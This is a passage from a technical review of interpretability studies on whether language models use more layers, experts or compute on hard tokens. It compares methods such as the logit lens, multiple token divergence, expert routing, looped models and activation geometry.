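They used 20 examples at each level of difficulty. The score did not rise with the difficulty rating of problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question in the MQuAKE dataset.

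In another test, they replaced one token's residual vector at a given layer with an average vector, to find out up to which layer the model still used the information at that position. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network. The later steps of the calculation did not use later layers, which they would have done if the model had computed each step from the result of the one before.

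Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and to versions trained for long reasoning. They looked for the *effective depth*, the layer where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They located it in three ways:

- where the layers' outputs begin to reinforce the residual vector on average, after a stretch in which they mostly cancel parts of it;
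- where the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum;
- where the top five tokens in the two predictions begin to overlap by more than 0.3.

They compared three benchmarks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition). The table gives effective depths for three of their twelve models.

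| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B (28 layers) | Reinforcement | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| | KL divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| | Top-five overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Reinforcement | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | KL divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Reinforcement | 43 | 46 | 46 |
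| | KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that models do not use more of their depth on harder tasks. Most of the differences are small and go in both directions. But the value of 1 for the smallest model on GSM8K is very unlikely to be a real effective depth, and the researchers acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. The benchmarks differ in subject and format as well as difficulty.

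### Hard tokens and hard tasks

These null results conflict with the earlier findings less than they seem to. Gupta and colleagues compared individual tokens, while the null results come from comparing whole problems, and even the solution to a very hard problem contains many easy tokens. Suppose 90 tokens in a 100-token solution settle at layer 20 and ten hard ones settle at layer 26. The average is 20.6. If the ten hard tokens settle at layer 30 in a harder problem, the average rises only to 21, a difference that could easily be missed in a small sample.

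Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that both null results are averages over all the tokens in an answer. This objection applies more strongly to Hu, Zhou and Zhang than to Csordás and colleagues, who recorded the largest effect on any later token when they skipped layers. They did this because they expected a model to need some layers only rarely.

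The depth score also largely misses layers that change only the current prediction, because it measures what a layer contributes to *later* tokens. The studies of settling detect late changes to the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, and they too found that readouts came to resemble the final prediction mostly in the second half of the model. The two sides largely agree about what happens in those layers but disagree about whether to call it deeper computation.

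Curth and colleagues designed a test that avoids the averaging problem. They gave models short stories about a family, each ending in an unfinished sentence like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the model had to complete with a single token such as "grandson". To answer correctly, the model had to combine two to ten family relations. They tested models from GPT-2 up to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on 100 stories of each length.

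In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it rose several layers earlier on the easier stories. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and then restored the original activation at one position and layer, to find where the model used that relation. Models generally used more layers to combine the information in longer stories. But longer stories also contain more text, so the extra layers may partly reflect length rather than difficulty.

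Further training on the task made the effect clearer, especially when the researchers did not try to preserve the model's general language ability. Csordás and colleagues had similarly found that small models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, especially looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers on harder problems, but they seem to learn this only weakly from ordinary pretraining.

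### When an answer becomes readable

A late change in a readout marks the layer where an answer became readable, but it doesn't measure how many components produced that answer. Suppose "the" starts 2.45 logits ahead of "Paris". In one model, a single head in layer 25 adds 3 to the logit for "Paris". In another, each layer adds 0.1, so "Paris" takes the lead at layer 25. The settling layer is 25 in both models, but the prediction depends on one component in the first and on at least 25 in the second.

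The logit lens can also miss work that the model has already done. An early layer may compute the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode, and a later layer may just convert it.

Some late changes have little to do with finding the answer. On the longest family stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first up to half the time in its middle layers, but only 10% of the time at the end, when a blank line to fill in often ranked first. Curth and colleagues think this may be because its later training tuned it to a different format. In almost all their models, the final layers also somewhat reduced the probability of the family words. This may adjust the model's confidence, as the entropy neurons described earlier do.

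Interventions can show that a readout corresponds to something the model does. Gupta and colleagues copied activations from a question about sentiment, with the options "positive" and "negative", into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied activations in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in later layers. The tuned lens had predicted where this switch would happen in three of their four models. The experiment confirms when the model commits to a set of options, but doesn't show how many heads and neurons are involved.

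Late settling doesn't favour the diffuse hypothesis over the weaker-evidence hypothesis, since small changes in the last layers can reorder close candidates under either. The fallback hypothesis might predict early settling, since a common word can lead from the first layer and stay there if no later layer ranks another word higher.

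## Measured compute: how much processing each token needs

Several studies use more direct measures of processing than settling layers, but they don't all measure the same thing. The compute a prediction *needs* is the least processing that would produce it, whereas the compute a model *allots* is the processing it actually runs, which is the same for every token in an ordinary transformer. Even when a model allots enough compute, it may run the wrong components, meaning that others of the same size would have given a better prediction.

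### Comparing a model with a shortcut

Herrmann and colleagues estimate needed compute by checking whether a much shallower network would have made the same prediction. Some language models come with a small extra module that predicts tokens in advance, which can speed up generation. The module receives the full model's final vector from the previous position and the embedding of the newest token, but passes them through only one transformer block. *Multiple token divergence* (MTD) measures how far its prediction is from the full model's:

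MTD = KL(full model's prediction ‖ shortcut's prediction)

Three invented cases show how MTD differs from loss. (The last one treats all wrong answers as a single token.)

| Context | Full model's probability for the next token | Shortcut's probability | Loss | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A string of random digits | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0 |
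| "17 × 23 =" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

The next random digit is hard to predict, but more layers don't help. The product of a multiplication has a low loss only because the full model performs computation that the shortcut can't.

An earlier measure by some of the same researchers, PHi loss (for "prediction of hidden states"), is meant to measure this work inside the network. They insert a bottleneck between the lower and upper layers, which turns the vector at each position into a noisy code. A small module predicts each code from the previous ones, and PHi loss is the KL divergence between the code's actual distribution and the predicted one. The bottleneck can make the model worse and needs extra training that is sometimes unstable, and the results depend on where it is placed.

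To test both measures, Herrmann and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on five tasks:

- reciting memorized sequences;
- continuing text in one of ten formal languages seen in training;
- continuing text in an unknown formal language, whose rules the model must infer from the prompt;
- predicting random tokens;
- predicting random tokens where some stretches appear twice, so the model can copy them.

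Only the unknown language requires much computation. MTD was high on this task and low on the other four, including the random tokens. This difference appeared only when the shortcut could see the newest token. Without that token, MTD was also high for the ten familiar languages. Recognizing one of ten languages takes little information, but it changes the prediction a lot.

The unknown languages also varied in complexity, which the researchers measured by the length of the shortest description of their rules. More complex languages had higher losses (a correlation of 0.37), so a measure that only tracked loss would also have correlated with complexity. With loss held constant, MTD still had a correlation of 0.52 with complexity. This is the clearest evidence so far that two equally hard predictions can need different amounts of processing.

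On real mathematics problems, the relationship was much weaker. Herrmann and colleagues tested MiMo-7B, an open model with a built-in shortcut, on the MATH dataset. Average MTD over the provided solutions rose with the difficulty rating (0.18), while average loss fell (−0.25). So solutions to harder problems were easier to predict token by token but depended more on the full network. The pattern was similar for solutions that MiMo-7B wrote itself, and weaker in Mistral 7B.

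A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. This may help explain why Csordás and colleagues found no link between depth and difficulty on MATH, since 20 problems at each of five levels could easily be too few to detect an effect that small.

When the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the correct one had the lower MTD, meaning less processing, 67% of the time. But earlier work using PHi loss on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had found more processing in correct answers.

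MTD also depends on the shortcut. A very powerful shortcut would bring it close to zero, while a very weak one would make it little more informative than loss. Because the shortcut starts from the full model's previous vector, it can use the results of any work done at earlier positions without repeating that work. A large divergence could come from a single attention head, so MTD doesn't measure breadth.

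### The smallest model that predicts a token

Du and colleagues measured compute with whole models instead of a shortcut. They took 1,800 answers from Qwen2.5-72B to mathematics and programming problems, all of which had passed a correctness check. For each token, they gave the preceding text to models of different sizes and looked for the smallest one whose top prediction was that token. The number of arithmetic operations this model performs is the token's *sufficient compute*. This is an upper bound on the compute the token needs, since a model they didn't test might predict it with fewer operations.

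Most tokens needed very little processing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, matched 92% to 95% of tokens, depending on the benchmark. The smallest models in two other families, OLMo-2 and a set of Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, matched 89% to 92%.

In all three families, the 10% of tokens that needed the most compute took 64% to 80% of the estimated total. But some tokens had no matching model, and the researchers assumed that these needed twice the compute of the family's largest model. Without these tokens, the range was 26% to 60%. The share also depends on the spread of model sizes. For example, if compute is proportional to model size, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model matches 99 of 100 tokens while only a 72-billion-parameter model matches the last, that one token takes 59% of the total.

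Exact matching can also make a token seem to need extra processing when it doesn't. Qwen2.5-72B sampled its answers, so it didn't always write its own most likely token. If "So" and "Thus" would both work, a small model that ranks "Thus" first fails whenever Qwen2.5-72B happened to write "So". Sufficient compute therefore reflects both real difficulty and arbitrary choices of wording, much as loss does.

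Arbitrary choices don't seem to explain everything, because different model families tended to need larger models for the same words. Du and colleagues compared Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Falcon3 on answers by Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. After they controlled for position and for each word's loss under two models, the rank correlations between families were 0.32 to 0.48. The correlation between Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 changed little when they also controlled for word frequency and approximate entropy. Counting a match whenever the token was among a model's top five predictions also made little difference.

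It isn't clear what the words that need larger models have in common. A word's frequency, length and position, and whether it contained digits or operators, together explained only about 3% of the variation in how large a model it needed. The model families may also give similar results partly because they trained on some of the same text.

Sufficient compute doesn't show what happens inside any one network. A comparison with FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that learned to skip layers on some tokens, comes closer. Du and colleagues found that FlexiDepth tended to run more layers on words that needed larger models in the other families (a correlation of about 0.21). The correlation was only 0.06 when FlexiDepth copied text but about 0.4 when it multiplied numbers, although its answers to the multiplications were wrong. The comparison controlled for position and word length but not for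 loss.

Matching most tokens also doesn't mean a model can solve the problem. In the main test, every model received the correct preceding text, even after it had predicted a wrong token. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the smallest Qwen2.5 model wrote up to 64 tokens in the middle of a solution otherwise written by the 72-billion-parameter model, and by 54 points when the smallest model wrote the whole solution.

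### Models that vary how much they run

Some models contain many components that they use only on some tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with a set of separate networks called experts. A small router scores every expert for each token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores:

layer output = Σ g_i × E_i(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here x is the vector entering the layer and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The weights g_i are the softmax of the selected experts' scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of its 128 experts in each layer. Because k is fixed, easy and hard tokens receive the same compute.

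*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) lets the number of active experts vary from token to token. An expert runs whenever its score is above zero, and a penalty during training keeps the average number of active experts near a target. In a small model with eight experts per layer and a target of one, rare tokens such as "©" and "OTAL" activated more experts than common ones such as "the" and line breaks.

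Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *LD-MoLE*, where they fine-tuned existing models with small add-on experts. Among the 200 most common tokens in their data, the less frequent ones tended to activate more experts. They present this as evidence that harder tokens need more experts, but they measured token frequency rather than loss, and only for common tokens.

Both studies also sorted tokens by the one the model had just read, not by how hard the next one was to predict. The token after "©" is often an easily predicted year, while hundreds of nouns could follow "the". The results suggest that models use more compute to process rare words, which may be necessary to work out what those words mean, but they don't show that models use more compute for uncertain predictions.

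It is also unclear whether the rare tokens needed the additional experts. Without a penalty, ReMoE models tend to activate more experts on all tokens. With the penalty, the number of active experts shows where extra experts helped most during training relative to the penalty.

### Running the right experts

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026) kept the number of experts fixed and tested whether the router had chosen good ones. They used correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to the hardest problems in MATH. At each token, they tried 32 alternative sets of eight experts in the last layer, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be chosen. They compared the probability that each set gave to the actual next token.

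They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets: *confident* (above 0.9), *ambiguous* (0.5 to 0.9) and *fragile* (0.5 or less).

| Group | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Average probability with router's set | Average probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
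| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly matters on confident tokens but matters a lot on fragile ones, where the router's set was almost never the best. A set picked at random would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time. The router's set was among the top ten for 37% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance, so its choices were mediocre.

The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at about 11 points in the first and 13 in the middle. It also appeared in three other models, ranging from 12 to 25 points. In one of them, OLMoE-1B-7B, the router chose the best set of experts for 6.4% of fragile tokens, which is somewhat better than chance.

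Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to training. The loss depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no information about whether others would have done better on that token. Developers usually add a term that encourages roughly equal use of all experts, but it doesn't compare experts on individual tokens either.

The 20-point gap probably overstates how much a better router could achieve, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best set of experts after seeing which token came next. Suppose "So" and "Thus" are equally good continuations, and one set of experts gives "So" a slightly higher probability while another does the same for "Thus". One of the two sets will look better whichever word follows, but no router could have predicted which. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the next token was chosen by chance.

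They therefore retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor the sets that had worked better on tokens with a loss above 0.1. In both models they tried, this slightly raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a competition problem was correct. But on solutions written by the original Qwen model, the average next-token probability in the fragile group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although the group's membership also changed a little. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that some hard predictions are poor because the wrong components ran, in which case running more components might not help.

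### Repeating the same layers

A looped language model passes its vectors through the same layers many times. Huginn-0125 runs two layers once, then four layers 32 times, then two more layers once, so each token goes through 132 layers' worth of processing. In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) applied the logit lens after every loop to see whether the repeated processing improved predictions.

For most tokens, the winning token's lead over its closest rival grew from loop to loop. For some it peaked early and then shrank, and Yu and colleagues call these *hard tokens*. If m_i is the final winner's lead after loop i, measured in logits, a token is hard when

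(largest m_i) − m_32 > 1.5

A token counts as hard if, for example, the lead rises to 5 and ends at 3, but it counts as easy if two candidates stay almost level throughout, however uncertain the model is. A hard token is therefore not the same as one with high loss or high entropy, though the hard tokens usually had high entropy.

Hard tokens made up about 10% to 15% of the text and were often numbers, arithmetic operators, or words that begin a new step, such as "So". They were slightly more common in wrong solutions. On grade-school mathematics problems, 11.1% of tokens in wrong solutions and 9.4% in correct ones had a lead that peaked early and then shrank, but were not overtaken by another token in the second half of the loops.

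Yu and colleagues also replaced up to five tokens in each correct solution with random choices from the model's top three candidates. Replacing hard tokens made 53% of the mathematics solutions wrong, compared with 31% for easy tokens. The difference is weak evidence about reasoning, because the rest of the solution stayed the same and the grade depended only on the final answer. A replacement could hardly affect the grade unless it changed the answer or the wording around it.

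A second experiment let the model continue from the changed tokens. The researchers lowered the scores of tokens that the model had favoured in an early loop, which raised accuracy on these problems from 33.2% to 36.4%. Applying the change only to hard tokens, about a tenth of the total, produced most of this gain, raising accuracy to 35.7%. Applying it only to easy tokens raised accuracy to 34.7%. What happens at the hard tokens therefore seems to affect the final answer.

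This doesn't mean the later loops were harmful. Where the final top-ranked token had lost first place at some point in the second half of the loops, the researchers replaced it with the other token that had ranked first most often. This corrected 9.9% of wrong answers but made 23.9% of correct ones wrong. When they instead stopped looping once the model's internal vectors had almost stopped changing, the model ran about twice as fast and was no less accurate, so evidently many tokens didn't need all 32 loops.

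Huginn runs the same four layers in every loop, so hard tokens can't use layers that easy ones don't. The weaker-evidence hypothesis would predict a lead that shrinks while the same layers keep running, though a readout can't rule out that more heads and neurons within those layers contribute.

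## The geometry of activations on easy and hard inputs

The vector at each token position is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can describe its geometry by checking whether a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, where the vector lies relative to those of other tokens, and how it changes from one token to the next. Several studies have compared these properties on easy and hard inputs. One found that harder questions produce sparser activations, which seems to contradict another's finding that harder texts produce higher-dimensional ones.

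### Energy in a few coordinates

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the *last hidden state*, which is the vector after the final layer at the last token of the prompt. Their main measure is Top-k Energy, the share of the vector's squared length that lies in its largest coordinates:

Top-k Energy = (sum of h_i² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of h_i² over all coordinates)

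"Largest" means largest in absolute value. A higher value of the measure means a sparser vector, one dominated by fewer coordinates, although the others need not be zero. Doubling the whole vector does not change the measure.

In a vector with ten coordinates, the top 10% is a single coordinate. If all ten are 1, the Top-10% Energy is 1/10, or 0.10. If one is 3 and the other nine are 1, it is 9/18, or 0.50.

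Top-k Energy describes a vector's individual coordinates, so it depends on the choice of axes. If we rotated the space until the all-ones vector lay along one axis, its Top-10% Energy would rise from 0.10 to 1, but its length and its angles with other vectors would stay the same. A sparse vector therefore doesn't necessarily carry less information.

Jin and colleagues made inputs harder in four ways:

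- they took mathematics problems with higher difficulty ratings;
- they raised the number of options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then 20;
- they gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training;
- they lengthened the background text before a question from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters, mostly without letting them write out their reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when the models did. All four changes made the last hidden state sparser on average. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems at five difficulty levels, the correlation between level and sparsity in Qwen2.5-7B had an absolute value above 0.89 for each of three sparsity measures. Top-10% Energy also had a correlation of −0.915 with accuracy.

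### Averages and single problems

Those correlations are computed from five averages, one per difficulty level, and with so few points almost any steady trend gives a high correlation. Jin and colleagues say the effect is noisy on individual examples. They also tested 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty ratings. The p-values for Qwen2.5-7B were below 10^−117, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce that. For two smaller Qwen models, the correlations between a problem's difficulty and its Top-10% Energy were 0.13 and 0.27, which account for about 2% and 7% of the variation.

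The effect is also clearest in the final layer. At layer 8 of the smallest Qwen model, harder problems had slightly *lower* Top-10% Energy (−0.09). When the background text grew longer, the middle layers barely changed and only the last ones became sparser. These results are evidence against the idea that hard questions change the computation throughout the network.

Two of the four changes, extra options and extra background, also lengthen the prompt. The contradictory passages are a cleaner comparison because they differ from the originals by only a word or two. They raised Top-10% Energy by about 0.05 in Qwen2.5-3B.

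The largest difference came from putting a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question, which doesn't obviously make the question harder. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average Top-5% Energy for questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" was 0.76 after a random word, compared with 0.57 after a sentence on a related subject, 0.58 after an irrelevant sentence and 0.60 after a false one. Jin and colleagues conclude that sparsity reflects how far an input is from the training data. That fits this result better than difficulty does, but the random-word prompts were also much shorter and began with a fragment instead of a sentence.

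Jin and colleagues didn't compare sparsity with the loss or entropy of the next token. The vector at the end of the prompt predicts the first token of the reply, which may be a routine word such as "To" even when the mathematics is hard.

They also used sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching them to the new problem in both topic and sparsity. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for an existing method of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems.

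### A training run on an artificial knowledge graph

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and some facts follow from others by rules. For example, if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, then relation 3 links x to z. The models learned to predict the next character in short strings that encoded the facts.

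The researchers compared facts from the training data with two kinds of unseen facts that the model could only derive. The table shows results for the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, after 2,500 training steps.

| Test facts | Accuracy | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 45.67% |
| Derived by rules of three or more steps | 63% | 45.86% |
| Derived by rules of one or two steps | 38% | 46.22% |

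Sparsity rises as accuracy falls, but only by about half a percentage point in total. Energy on the facts seen in training changed more, by 0.77 points, between steps 1,500 and 2,500. In the smaller models, activations were also sparsest on the hardest facts, by a small margin, but the other two groups were not in the expected order.

The shorter rules were harder, probably in large part because their questions were more ambiguous. Short rules are easy to satisfy, so a question often had several correct answers, while a long chain usually led to only one. Much of the loss in the hardest group would then come from the entropy of the data.

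During a longer run, Top-5% Energy rose from 0.275 to a peak of about 0.318 at roughly step 1,300, while accuracy climbed from about 10% to over 60%. By step 5,000, Top-5% Energy had fallen back to 0.278 and accuracy was around 75%. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as *feature selection*, in which the model concentrates on a few useful coordinates, and the fall as *consolidation*, in which it spreads what it has learned over many. Under this interpretation, activations on unfamiliar inputs would stay sparse because the model has not consolidated those inputs.

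The account is plausible, but the untrained network's activations were already as dense as the trained network's, so a dense vector is not by itself a sign that the model has learned to handle an input well.

The mathematical argument for the two phases doesn't settle the matter either. It explains the early phase by weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's parameters, but these models were trained without weight decay. The proof gives separate conditions under which average activation size must fall or rise, but it doesn't show that a training run will meet both in turn. It also doesn't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

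### The dimension of a token cloud

The evidence for higher dimension comes from analyzing all the tokens of a text together. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the vectors of a text's tokens at one layer as a cloud of points. They estimated the cloud's *intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to locate a point within it. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

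The main method estimates dimension by comparing each point's distance to its fourth-nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. The closer the two distances are, the higher the dimension. On a line, the fourth-nearest neighbour is about twice as far away as the second-nearest. On a flat sheet it is about 1.41 times as far, because area grows with the square of distance, and in ten dimensions it is about 1.07 times as far.

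They applied this to 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The dimension was typically around ten, out of 4,096, and peaked in the early to middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reports a peak in the middle layers of every model it examined.

Passages with a higher average loss had a higher dimension in all four models, starting from the early layers. In OPT 6.7B the rank correlation was about 0.7, much stronger than the correlation between Top-k Energy and the difficulty of single problems. Viswanathan and colleagues also raised the dimension by shuffling a passage's tokens or by replacing as few as 10% of its words at random.

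The proposed explanation for the connection between dimension and loss starts at the last layer. The unembedding preserves the dimension of the activation cloud almost exactly (the dimensions before and after it have a correlation of 0.98). In Llama, the dimension of the logits has a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of the predictions, and over 1,024 tokens average entropy is close to average loss.

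A simple case shows why dimension and entropy might be related. If D tokens are possible, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, the expected entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ ln D − 0.42

This gives 1.9 nats for 10 tokens and 4.2 nats for 100. Predictions with more freedom to vary have higher entropy on average. But the example assumes that predictions vary over every possible distribution, which real ones don't, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof.

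The explanation also works less well before the last layer. The researchers used the tuned lens to calculate the average entropy of the provisional predictions at each layer. In the GPT-2 models, this entropy correlated positively with dimension from the early layers on. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20 and became positive only in the late layers, which the researchers do not explain.

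The measure works best with at least 500 tokens, so it can't be used on a single prediction. A high value for a difficult passage means that its cloud is more complicated, but we can't tell from it which tokens made it so. The type of text may also affect both how hard a passage is to predict and how complicated its cloud is. For example, repetitive text would be easy to predict and would probably produce many similar vectors, whatever mechanisms the model used.

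Results also differ when the cloud contains one token from each of many texts. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling then *lowers* the dimension. They also collected three earlier correlations between this kind of dimension and loss: 0.51, 0.13 and −0.46. Only the first was statistically significant. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate Llama models had a lower dimension in the last layer, but this compares models rather than inputs.

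### Bends in the path

The vectors of successive tokens also trace a path through the space. If the path is fairly straight, a model could in principle predict where it goes next by continuing the line. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are less certain where the path bends. With x_k as the vector at token k, the step from one token to the next is v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

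curvature = arccos( v_k · v_(k+1) / (|v_k| × |v_(k+1)|) )

Steps in the same direction give an angle of 0 degrees, and a right-angled turn gives 90. The researchers used the average of three recent angles to predict the entropy of the next-token distribution.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, higher curvature was associated with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers, where paths are straightest. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature explains only around 2% of the variation in entropy. In Pythia, the correlation was very weak at the start of training and rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through.

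King and colleagues then changed the activations directly. At a single token in a middle layer, they shifted the vector in 300 different ways, each time by a fifth of the distance to the next token's vector, and recalculated curvature and entropy. Curvature and entropy were reliably related when the shifts followed directions in which that text's own path had moved, and most strongly when the shifts lay in the plane of the path's last two steps. Shifts in random directions, or in the directions along which activations generally vary most, produced no reliable relationship.

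This is better evidence than a correlation, since the input stayed the same. But a push within that plane also changes the vector's position, and entropy may respond to that more than to the angle. In Pythia's late layers, the same pushes reversed the relationship, but they also scrambled the ranking of candidate tokens, so King and colleagues don't consider the reversal meaningful.

They also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. Straighter paths made these models slightly more confident, with lower entropy than ordinary models, but their loss on held-out text was about the same. They measured the change in entropy only on sentences where the training had moved curvature in the intended direction.

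### Sparse vectors in a high-dimensional cloud

Vectors can be sparser individually while the cloud they form has more dimensions. For example, suppose ten vectors have ten coordinates each, and each vector is nonzero in only one coordinate, a different one for each vector. Each has the highest possible Top-10% Energy, 1, and together they point in ten independent directions. By contrast, ten different nonzero multiples of the all-ones vector each have the lowest possible value, 0.10, but all lie on one line.

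A third kind of measurement compares one vector from each of many texts. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped 100,000 passages by average loss and measured the cosine distance between final-layer vectors within each group. Cosine distance is 0 for two vectors pointing the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Vectors of hard passages were closer together than those of easy ones, and the trend was stronger in deeper layers. Vectors were also closer together for questions a model answered wrongly than for questions it answered correctly.

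| Study | What it measured | On harder inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Coordinates of one vector at the end of a prompt | A few coordinates dominate more |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Vectors of all tokens in one text | The cloud has more dimensions |
| King and colleagues | Steps between successive tokens in one text | The path bends slightly more |
| Li and colleagues | One vector from each of many texts | The vectors lie closer together |

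"Harder" refers to question difficulty in the table's first row, average loss in the second and fourth, and entropy in the third.

None of the four quantities measures breadth in the sense of how many components a prediction depends on. One attention head can change every coordinate of the residual stream, and a thousand neurons can all write to the same few coordinates. The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder is another separate quantity.

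### Outlier dimensions

In many models, a few coordinates of the last layer are very large on most inputs. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies what these coordinates do. It counts a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 Wikipedia fragments is within the top 1% of all values in the layer. Eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates.

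One experiment set the outliers to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next word's first token. Another kept only the outliers. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
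| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Removing Pythia-12B's outliers increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Keeping only the outliers reduced that number to 195, and the model chose "the" for almost a third of the fragments.

The outliers favour common words, but the model can still predict other words because the other coordinates can outweigh the outliers. Macocco and colleagues tested this in contexts where Pythia-12B predicted "States", correctly or not. The model chose this token equally often with and without the outliers. In these contexts, the outliers still added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when the model predicted "the", but the thousands of other coordinates together added more to the logit of "States".

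The outliers therefore act like a constant boost to common words. A boost of 5 logits multiplies a token's odds by about 150 relative to a token without it, so the model needs strong evidence from the context to predict a rarer word. Fixed parameters in the last MLP and the final normalization seem to keep the outliers large. Stolfo and colleagues had found individual neurons that also adjust predictions towards or away from word frequencies, and these neurons and the outliers may be parts of one mechanism.

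Five of the eight models showed the full pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers hardly affected accuracy. In Stable-12B, removing them did affect accuracy, but the outliers didn't favour common words.

### Are sparse states a fallback to common words?

These results suggest an explanation for why hard questions produce sparse final states. When the context contains little useful information, the context-dependent coordinates might shrink while the outliers stay the same. The outliers would then make up a larger share of the energy, and the prediction would move towards common words, as the fallback hypothesis implies.

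The earlier ten-coordinate example shows how this would work. Suppose the coordinate of 3 is an outlier and the nine coordinates of 1 come from the context. Top-10% Energy is then 0.50. If the context's contribution halves, the nine coordinates become 0.5 and Top-10% Energy rises to 9/11.25, or 0.80, although the outlier has not changed.

The same change would bring the vectors of different texts closer together. Suppose two vectors share the outlier of 3, and their context parts each have a length of 3 and are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine distance is 0.5. If both context parts halve in length, it falls to 0.2. Li and colleagues found a trend in this direction, and Kang and colleagues found that a network's predictions also become more similar as inputs move away from the training data.

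Separate evidence suggests that average states encode a default. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the mean state of its small model, read through the unembedding, ranked common tokens such as "and" and "the" highest. Liu and colleagues found that reducing λ, their measure of how strongly a prediction draws on word frequencies, improved the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems. Increasing λ made the model worse, as did equally large changes in random directions.

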